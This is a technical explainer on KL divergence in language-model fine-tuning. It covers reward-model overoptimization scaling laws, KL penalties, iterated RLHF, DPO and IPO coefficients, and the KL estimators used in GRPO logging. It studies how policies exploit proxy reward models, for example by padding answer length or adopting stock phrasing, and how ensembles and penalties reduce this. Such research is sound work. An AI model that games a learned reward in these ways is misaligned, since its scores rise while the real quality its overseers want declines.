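The team attributes the fall, and most of the β term, to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. The team had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup. On this account, β shrinks as the reward model grows because larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar text.

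The two causes may not be fully separable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader doubted that each term could represent one cause. An author replied that the effect of independent noise can be separated, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Why PPO uses more KL

Best-of-n only reweights the reference model's responses, making none of them more than n times as likely, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO has no such cap, and each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps would take a run from 10 nats to about 40.

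The small-change argument from the previous section helps explain why. In that argument, KL is proportional to the square of the size of the change. If every step pushes the policy in a similar direction by a similar amount, that size grows in proportion to the number of steps, so KL grows with the square of the number of steps.

Some of PPO's KL may also come from changes that don't raise the reward. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and a policy learns to open every answer that way. This habit alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about the KL of best-of-270, without improving the answers. By the small-change formula, if such changes halve the correlation between reward and the change in probability, the policy needs four times the KL for the same gain in reward.

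Even within PPO, the KL needed to reach a given reward can vary. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) changed only how PPO receives the reward. Normally the whole score arrives at the last token, and PPO has to infer which earlier tokens contributed to it. They instead spread the score over the response according to the reward model's attention to each token. They proved that a policy optimal for the spread-out reward is also optimal for the original one. At almost every KL, their version reached a higher reward than standard PPO. They measured the reward used in training, so the result doesn't show how the change affects the gold reward.

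In the same comparison, the KL of standard PPO rose too far and then came back down as training converged. Chan and colleagues point out that stopping training at a target KL could end such a run too early.

### Comparing amounts of optimization

Earlier in 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* had treated KL as the measure of how much optimization a method has done. Gao and colleagues limited this use to comparisons within a single method, where KL gave smooth trends and consistent peaks. They wrote that the same KL can represent very different amounts of optimization in different methods. One of them later explained in the LessWrong discussion that they had used KL mostly because earlier studies did.

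KL can also understate how much behavior has changed. If the reference model answers a yes-or-no question with "no" 10% of the time, a policy that always answers "no" has a KL of only 2.3 nats on that question. If one prompt in a hundred is that question and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the average KL is 0.023 nats.

Gao and colleagues suggested proxy reward as a better common scale, because both methods are used to increase it. The curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward than against KL. This agrees with the 2020 finding that labelers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good at the same average reward. But PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

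As a scale, proxy reward is only meaningful for one reward model. A team can use it to choose between PPO and best-of-n with a given reward model, but not to compare its policy with another team's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of overoptimization to DPO, which has no separate reward model.

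### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the one experiment that used a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several KL coefficients, using a proxy reward model of the same size. With the larger coefficients, the KL leveled off. But when the team plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for all the coefficients overlapped. A policy trained with a penalty had no higher gold reward than one trained without it and stopped at the same KL.

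The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL, so it only widened the gap between the two scores. The team therefore left the penalty out of their other PPO runs.

This result qualifies Ziegler and colleagues' finding that longer training could raise the reward at a given KL. Their classifier both supplied the reward and defined success, so any extra reward counted as a real gain. With a learned proxy, some or all of the extra reward may be error in the proxy.

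Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. Gao, writing as leogao on the Alignment Forum, said he was less confident in this result than in others from the paper. He also had no data on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL resemble each other. The two policies could have the same average gold reward and still produce quite different answers.

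Even when Gao and colleagues removed the KL penalty, PPO's own limit on each update still constrained the policy. This limit made the KL from the reference grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

Coste and colleagues later tested the KL penalty with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, mislabeling a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, only a KL coefficient as large as 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it substantially lowered the final gold reward. If the penalty worked exactly like early stopping, it could in principle stop a run at its peak gold reward. A coefficient of 0.2 may have held the policy well short of that peak, but Coste and colleagues compared final scores rather than scores at equal KL,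 so their result doesn't settle whether the penalty works like early stopping.

They had more success by changing the reward. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization in PPO without a notable loss of performance. Both methods also prevented overoptimization in best-of-n, which has no KL penalty. A plain average of the five scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one reward model with a badly inflated score can still pull the average up.

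### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Collecting new preference data partway through training should reduce overoptimization, because the new reward model learns from responses that the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues used the PPO law to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one gains (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), and the total is

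gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · ln k to the gold reward from a single round. In the earlier example, one round to the PPO peak, at a d of 7.4, gives a gold reward of 0.89. Two rounds over the same distance give 1.50, and four give 2.12. The α term does not change, so new data reduces the loss from unfamiliar text but not the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model.

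Adding distances is a strong assumption. Two rounds of 4 nats each have a d of 2, so adding them gives a d of 4, which is a KL of 16 nats from the original reference rather than 8. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on how KL grew within their runs. The formula also predicts more reward for every extra round, without limit. As k grows, each round becomes very short, and the law is known to fail at short distances. The team expected the estimate to break down at some number of rounds but could not say which.

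In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round but was still present in the fourth. For most of the methods they tried, the gains diminished after three rounds. The formula also predicts diminishing gains at a fixed total distance, where the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

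The agreement is loose, however, because the experiment didn't follow the formula's assumptions. Wolf and colleagues did not hold the total distance fixed, and they got their best results by training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far, which should make the reward model more robust and so lower β over time. In some variants, every round restarted from the original instruction-tuned model, so the distances could not accumulate across rounds. Restarting was robust, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

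Repeated rounds can also change the reference model for the KL. When Wolf and colleagues started a round from a blend of earlier policies, they penalized the KL from that blend instead of from the original model. A value of 5 nats in the fourth round of such a run doesn't include how far the policy moved in the first three.

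## DPO, which sets a coefficient but does not measure the KL

Unlike PPO and best-of-n, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It also uses no reinforcement learning, and trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same KL-regularized objective that PPO maximizes and keeps its KL coefficient, β, as the main setting. But DPO never generates text from the policy during training, so a DPO run produces no KL value unless someone measures it separately.

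### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the regularized optimum, opt(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln [ opt(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

A response's reward is therefore β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Computing that term would mean summing over all possible responses, but preferences depend only on differences in reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which most RLHF systems assume, gives the probability that people prefer response w to response l as σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log odds into a probability. The two Z terms cancel in the difference, leaving

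P(w preferred to l) = σ( β · [ log-ratio of w − log-ratio of l ] )

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown optimal policy and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If Δ is the margin, meaning the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β · Δ)

The policy is therefore also a reward model, whose implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term does not change the preferences or the optimal policy.

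PPO allows the rewards to be doubled without changing β, but DPO does not, because the preference odds fix the scale of its implicit reward. This removes one obstacle to comparing coefficients, but the scale still depends on an assumption about how noisy the labels are. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) writes the preference probability as σ((r(w) − r(l))/s), where s is the noise scale, and shows that DPO's β equals the KL coefficient divided by s. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with s = 2 therefore gives the same loss as a coefficient of 0.05 with s = 1, and the two cannot be distinguished from the preference data.

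### What the reference model does in the loss

For each preference pair, DPO uses the log-probabilities of both stored responses under the policy and the reference. The reference's values never change, so engineers can compute them once before training starts. Only the difference between the two reference values affects the loss, as a baseline for the same difference under the policy. If the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 nats below that of the rejected one, a policy that narrows the gap to 10 nats has a margin of 20, even though it still assigns the rejected response a much higher probability.

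Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

β · σ(−β · Δ)

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so Δ is zero and the weight is β/2. With β at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.012 as Δ rises to 20 nats, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly or gets right only narrowly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

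DPO computes its loss on stored responses, without sampling new ones from the policy. If the policy starts producing odd text during PPO training, the KL penalty applies to that text immediately. The same change affects the DPO loss only if it also alters the relative probabilities of the stored responses.

With complete data, DPO arrives at the same policy as ideal KL-penalized training. In the first section's example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Given unlimited comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the DPO loss at β = 1 is lowest when B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 1 and C's exceeds B's by 1. Only the optimal policy from that example meets both conditions, and its KL is 0.32 nats. So β has its usual meaning in principle, but this depends on what the data contain and on training the loss to its minimum.

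### The sentiment experiment

To compare DPO with PPO, Rafailov and colleagues measured the KL after the fact. They gave the model the opening of a movie review and rewarded positive continuations. The reference model was GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on reviews. A sentiment classifier labeled pairs of the reference model's continuations, always marking the more positive one as preferred. The same classifier served as the true reward in the evaluation.

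The team made 22 training runs across all methods. They used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. They also trained policies by plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses and by unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average true reward and its sequence-level KL(π || ref) on test prompts.

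This comparison is fair because it measures every method's KL in the same direction, against the same reference model and on the same prompts. DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model, so DPO's advantage can't come only from errors in PPO's reward model.

DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so PPO's lower curve probably reflects incomplete optimization, as in OpenAI's 2019 test with a sentiment classifier. The task also favored DPO, because the pairs came from the reference model, the labels had no noise, and they tracked the same quality that the team measured. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can use KL efficiently under those conditions, on one simple task with a small model.

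For larger models, the DPO paper compared win rates instead of reward at a given KL. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. A win rate alone doesn't show which method moved further from the reference model.

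### Responses outside the data

Suppose we keep the comparisons of A with B in the three-response example but have none involving C. The loss then fixes the ratio of B to A, at about 1.63 for β = 1, and does not constrain C at all:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | KL from the reference (nats) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38, 0.62, 0 | 0.35 | at its minimum |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.10 | at its minimum |
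| 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 1.16 | at its minimum |

The KL is modest only because C is common under the reference. If C were a nonsense string with a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰, a policy that produced it 90% of the time would have a KL of about 45 nats and still minimize the loss. At β = 1, the KL-regularized objective would subtract about 45 points from the same policy's reward.

DPO depends on coverage, meaning whether the comparisons include the kinds of responses that the trained policy might give. PPO samples from the policy, so any response that becomes common appears in the training batches, where the KL penalty applies to it. The reward model may still score that response wrongly, but the penalty depends only on the probabilities from the policy and the reference model. An offline method such as DPO trains only on stored responses, so those responses have to determine the policy's behavior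 on all the others.

In practice, a DPO run starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, so it doesn't jump to an arbitrary policy with the same loss. How the probabilities of unseen responses change depends on how the network generalizes. Lowering the probability of a rejected response must raise the probability of other responses, but the loss does not specify which ones.

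Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting preferences over samples from the reference model. When a public dataset came from an unknown model, they first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the data. Such mismatches are common; for example, UltraFeedback, which several studies below use, contains responses from four different language models, rated by GPT-4. A policy trained on it may learn mainly from text that it would rarely generate.

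### "KL" on preferred and rejected responses

The average log-ratio of the stored responses is easy to log during DPO training, but it should not be treated as a KL divergence, because a KL is never negative. Suppose the preferred response in a pair has lost 5 nats of log-probability since training began and the rejected one has lost 25. The margin is then 20 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, and the policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 88%. Yet the log-ratio of the preferred response is −5, and preferred responses could average −5 over the whole dataset.

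Many other changes would give the same loss:

| Log-ratio of the preferred response | Log-ratio of the rejected response | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 0 | −20 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −5 | −25 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −100 | −120 | 20 | 0.13 |

The average log-ratio equals the reverse KL only when the responses are sampled from the policy. When they are sampled from the reference, it equals minus the forward KL. If both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference, averaging over preferred and rejected responses together gives exactly minus the forward KL. In the example this average is −15, so the forward KL would be 15 nats, assuming the policy has not trained on these pairs.

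In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues use a similar approximation with only the preferred responses. They justify it on the grounds that the reference has usually been fine-tuned on those responses, so they resemble its own output. On this reading, we should expect the log-ratio on preferred responses to fall as the policy moves away from the reference, and the fall is not in itself a fault.

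The forward KL is still a poor guide to the reverse KL that PPO papers report. Best-of-64 has a reverse KL of only 3.2 nats, but its average log-ratio on ordinary samples from the reference would be about −59, which could be mistaken for a very large drift.

Some papers plot separate "KL" curves for preferred and rejected responses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, do this to compare their variant of DPO with SimPO, a method that needs no reference model. KL(π || ref) has one value for a given prompt, so two curves for the same prompts are a sign that the plot shows something else. One candidate is a sum along the stored response. At each position, it takes the KL between the two models' next-token distributions:

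Σ KL( ref(next token | x, tokens before t) || π(next token | x, tokens before t) )

Every term is at least zero, so this sum can't be negative. By the chain rule, its average would equal the forward KL if the stored responses were samples from the reference. The other candidate is the negated log-ratio of the stored response, which Wu and colleagues treat as an approximation to the sum in their theoretical analysis. For the pair above, the negated log-ratio is 5 for the preferred response and 25 for the rejected one, and neither number measures how far the policy's own responses have moved.

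"Forward KL" can also mean either direction, so it is safer to check the formula than the label. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, track KL(ref || π) during training and call it forward KL, as is usual. Kruzhilov uses the same term for KL(π || ref).

### Near-certain preferences

Even where the data cover the right responses, β limits the policy only if people sometimes disagree. Suppose a share p of labelers prefers w to l. With enough labels, the loss for that pair is lowest at

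Δ = ln [ p / (1 − p) ] / β

With β at 0.1, the best margin is 10 nats when p is 73%, 22 nats at 90% and 46 nats at 99%. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%. If every label for a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely, for any positive β. Lowering β only changes how quickly the loss levels off.

Most preference datasets record only one label for each pair, so labels are usually unanimous. A separate reward model would reduce some of the effect by giving finite scores, which KL-penalized training would then balance against the penalty. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term.

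The paper that introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) made this kind of argument. As Rafailov and colleagues summarize it, the loss in DPO always decreases with the margin, so it doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint. IPO uses a squared loss instead:

loss = (β · Δ − 1)²

This loss is lowest at Δ = 1/β, or 10 nats when β is 0.1, and it pushes the margin back down if the margin exceeds that value. Kruzhilov writes the IPO loss as (Δ − 1/(2β))², which puts the target at 5 nats for the same β. Two IPO runs with the same reported coefficient can therefore have target margins that differ by a factor of two.

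Fixing the margin still does not fix the KL. A pair can reach a margin of 10 nats with log-ratios of +5 and −5 or of −50 and −60, and the squared loss is the same for both.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no proxy reward that could rise while quality falls, but its output can still get worse with further training. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β · Δ), which is zero once the margin Δ reaches 1/β. For each method they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

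Win rates rose and then fell as the KL increased. With small values of β, which let the policies move furthest from the reference model, the policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, their KL kept growing and their win rates declined. Similar trends appeared with a Gemma 2 model and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

Smaller values of β led to larger KLs, but the same β produced very different KLs in different models. The 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and its summaries were worse. IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β and overoptimized less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss does not reward margins beyond 1/β, so unlimited margins can't fully explain the overoptimization. IPO also reduces margins that grow too large, which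 may matter more.

The PPO law from OpenAI's 2022 study, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the PPO law. The data therefore don't show that DPO overoptimizes like PPO rather than like best-of-n.

Unlike PPO, DPO has no separate reward model that could score unfamiliar text inaccurately. Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to an underconstrained problem, in which many different policies fit the same preferences. The example with no comparisons for C is a small case of this.

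They also found signs that the policies relied on length. In responses sampled from each policy, length explained more of the variation in log-ratio for weaker models and for runs with small KL budgets. When a policy is held close to its reference, much of its limited change may thus be in a simple feature such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't remove the decline.

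All of this is hard to predict from a training log. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both these training measures and the win rate.

### The best β

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested coefficients below 0.1, which was then the usual value for 7-billion-parameter chat models. They trained two models on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with a GPT-4 answer and corrects the results for length.

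| β | Mistral 7B, score (%) | Tulu 2 7B, score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate output |

The best β was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, with the same data and training recipe. For Tulu 2, halving β from its best value made the model worse than it had been before DPO, and halving β again ruined the model.

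Liu and colleagues also measured how often each policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Before training, the Mistral model did so for 44% of held-out pairs. After training at β = 0.1, it did so for only 50%, although the implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected response is still more probable. At β = 0.005, the policy ranked 70% of pairs correctly. But the smaller coefficients also produced more tokens with extreme changes in probability, which the team thought was a likely cause of the instability.

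A single β may suit some pairs better than others, so Lee and colleagues adjust it for each pair during training. They estimate the policy at a slightly higher or lower β by mixing the current policy's next-token scores with those of the reference, which takes no extra passes through the network. They lower β for a pair if lowering it would widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses and raising it would narrow the gap. They raise β in the opposite case.

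They compared methods at equal KL, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Anthropic's dialogue data and four starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. Their method's best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference during training, moved further from the original model than either method and had a lower win rate than theirs at the same KL. A small model named PairRM judged the responses, so the ranking's reliability depends on how well PairRM's choices match people's.

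### β as a step size

A smaller β in DPO should let the policy move further, but it also slows learning. The update weight, β · σ(−β · Δ), starts at β/2, so dividing β by ten also divides the initial weight by ten. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect on the first updates as dividing the learning rate by ten.

Kruzhilov separated the two effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with many values of β at a fixed learning rate. The table gives some of the results, each from the point in training where the run did best on held-out pairs:

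| β | KL(π || ref) per token (nats) | Mean margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

The KL rose as β fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, as the standard account predicts. At lower values of β, the KL fell, and at β = 0.0005 the policy had barely moved from the reference model. Runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.02 ended with similar KLs (0.35 and 0.29 nats per token), although the second β is 20 times the first. At the peak, a 300-token answer would have a sequence-level KL of around 300 nats.

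A simple stopping rule reproduces this shape. Suppose a pair stops contributing once its update weight falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for the noise in the gradients and the limited length of the run. The margin then stops growing at

Δ = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the weight is too small from the start and the policy stays near the reference. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values. Kruzhilov estimated τ to be about 0.0006 from the same runs, so the match supports the shape of the curve but isn't independent evidence of where the peak lies.

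Runs with nearly the same loss can also differ in KL. The loss depends only on the product β · Δ, so halving β and doubling the learning rate can leave the loss curve almost unchanged while the margins double. On UltraFeedback, a run with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate ended with held-out losses of 0.521 and 0.522. Their KLs were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token, and their scores on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair of runs on another dataset differed in KL by a factor of about ten, so the size of the difference isn't predictable either.

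Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero:

loss = (1/β) · ln [ (1 + exp(−β · Δ)) / 2 ]

The new loss has the same minimum as the standard loss, but its initial update weight is 1/2 for every β, so engineers can tune β and the learning rate separately. It also distinguishes runs with different margins. It isn't meant to train better models than a well-tuned standard loss, and in the paired tests its scores did not differ significantly from those of standard DPO at a matched learning rate.

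These experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the main experiments used plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of the effect of a smaller β. Kruzhilov still saw learning stall under AdamW when β was very small. The effect is probably weaker at more common settings, such as 0.01 to 0.1, but the KL that a given β produces still depends partly on the optimizer and learning rate.

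## GRPO and the estimators behind a logged KL

PPO and GRPO, unlike DPO, sample from the policy throughout training, so the software can log a KL at every step. DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in 2024 for training on math problems. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Two programs can log very different values for the same pair of models because they estimate the KL with different formulas or average the results differently.

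### Why the exact KL is out of reach

The KL is defined as a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) argue that we shouldn't expect an efficient way to compute the KL exactly for neural language models, since doing so is hard even for some much simpler models.

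At a single position, the sum has only 100,000 terms, and a model computes all these probabilities whenever it generates a token. But there are too many possible beginnings before that position to sum over, so training software works from sampled responses. Many programs keep only the log-probability of each sampled token, which saves memory and simplifies the code.

### k1, k2 and k3

In a 2020 blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for turning these log-probabilities into a KL estimate. Let r be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

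k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ · (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the log-ratio, so its average over the policy's samples is the KL by definition. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. But when the two models are similar, about half the samples give a negative k1, and the KL is the small remainder after the positive and negative values mostly cancel. This makes k1 noisy.

k2 is never negative, and each sample shows how far apart the models are. Its average isn't the KL, though it comes close when the models are similar.

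k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π · (ref/π) = Σ ref = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 stays unbiased. The term is large when k1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise. And because ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 can't be negative.

Schulman tested the formulas on ten million draws from pairs of Gaussian distributions. The table gives the standard deviation of a single sample as a multiple of the true KL.

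| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the smaller KL, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At the larger KL, it takes about 400 with k1 and 290 with k3, so k3's advantage shrinks quickly as the KL grows.

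### A model with two options per token

Suppose every token is either A or B. Regardless of the preceding tokens, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.7 and 0.3.

| Estimator | Value when the policy samples A | Value when it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.251 | −1.099 | 0.116 |
| k2 | 0.032 | 0.603 | 0.089 |
| k3 | 0.029 | 0.901 | 0.116 |

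The true KL is 0.116 nats per token. The estimators k1 and k3 average to this value, while k2 averages 24% too low. None of the three estimators measures the forward KL, which is 0.154 nats.

By the chain rule, a 200-token response has a sequence-level KL of 23.3 nats. Summing k1 or k3 over the tokens gives this value on average, while summing k2 gives 17.8. It also matters whether the software applies the formula to each token's log-ratio or to their sum. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the average of k2 as half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL. For the log-ratio of a whole 200-token response, this comes to 287, over 12 times the true KL.

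The log-ratio of one such response has a standard deviation of 5.7 nats, so an average over 64 responses would typically be off by about 0.7 nats. With k3 summed over tokens, the typical error would be about 0.5.

### Averaging over tokens or responses

Real responses vary in length, and their per-token KL varies too. Suppose a batch contains a 100-token response with a total log-ratio of 20 nats and a 900-token response with a total of 45. The logged KL could then be any of these:

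| Method | Logged value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sum over each response, then average the two | 32.5 |
| Average over all 1,000 tokens | 0.065 |
| Average within each response, then average the two | 0.125 |

The example code in Lambert's course sums the log-ratios over each response, as in the first row. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, averages over all tokens in a group of responses. DeepSeek's original version of GRPO averages within each response, then across the group.

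Only the average over all tokens can be converted to a sequence-level KL by multiplying it by the mean length. Here, 0.065 times 500 tokens gives the correct value of 32.5 nats. Averaging per response first gives 0.125, which converts to 62.5 nats, almost twice as much, because the short response counts as heavily as the long one despite having a ninth of the tokens. The result would be too low instead if long responses had the higher per-token KL.

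### Negative readings

k1 can be negative even when nothing is wrong. In the two-option example, 10% of tokens have a negative log-ratio. The summed log-ratio is negative for 26% of 10-token responses, but for only about 0.01% of 200-token responses. Batch averages can also fall below zero by chance early in training, when the true KL is still close to zero.

An average that stays negative usually means that the sampled tokens don't come from the distribution that the software scores as the policy. If they come from some other distribution q, then

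average k1 = KL(q || ref) − KL(q || π)

This is negative whenever q is closer to the reference than to the policy. One common cause is a mismatch in temperature. Suppose the software generates text at one temperature but computes all log-probabilities at temperature 1. In the two-option example, this gives

| Sampling temperature | Share of A | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96% | 0.195 | 0.065 |
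| 1 | 90% | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 75% | −0.086 | 0.247 |

At temperature 2, a 200-token response would have an average logged k1 of −17 nats. If the software subtracts β times this value from the reward, with β at 0.1, the error adds 1.7 points to the reward.

k3 would hide the mistake. It stays positive at every temperature, even though at temperature 2 it is more than double the true KL. The software documentation in PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* includes a warning about this. If the tokens come from any other source, the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

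Other generation settings can have a similar effect. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a Hugging Face forum thread, quotes an explanation of the problem. Training may flatten the policy's distribution, making its top tokens less likely than under the reference, but top-k sampling still picks them. If we swap the two models in the example, so that the policy has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the reference has 0.9 and 0.1, always choosing A gives a log-ratio of −0.25 at every token.

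A minimum response length distorts the logged KL by blocking the token that ends a response. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 99% and the reference gives it only 10%. All other tokens together then have a probability of 1% under the policy and 90% under the reference, so forcing the policy to continue contributes a log-ratio of around −4.5. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library recommends turning off top-k sampling, top-p sampling and the minimum length.

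Mismatched software is harder to notice. Large training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the same weights can give slightly different probabilities in each. Suppose the generating program also computes the reference's log-probabilities, while the training program computes the policy's. At the start of training, the policy and reference have the same weights, so q equals the reference and the formula reduces to −KL(q || π). A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token would be logged as −10 nats over a 10,000-token response. The correct value is zero before the first update, so engineers can check for the problem then.

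Padding tokens, which fill out shorter responses so that software can process them together with longer ones, can also cause errors if they are included in the KL. If the policy assigns them lower probability than the reference does, each one adds a negative number to the sum. At −0.3 nats each, 100 padding tokens would turn the correct 23 nats in the example into −7. Even if padding adds nothing to the sum, including it in the token count makes the per-token average too low.

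### Lower-variance estimates

k3 is not always less noisy than k1. Suppose the policy has almost abandoned B, with a probability of 0.0001, while the reference still gives it 0.3. The true KL is 0.356 nats per token. About 90% of 1,000-token batches contain no B, and in those batches k1 averages 0.357 but k3 only 0.057. If B comes up once, its r of 3,000 raises the average k3 of the batch to about 3. The estimator is still unbiased, but most readings are far too low and a few are far too high.

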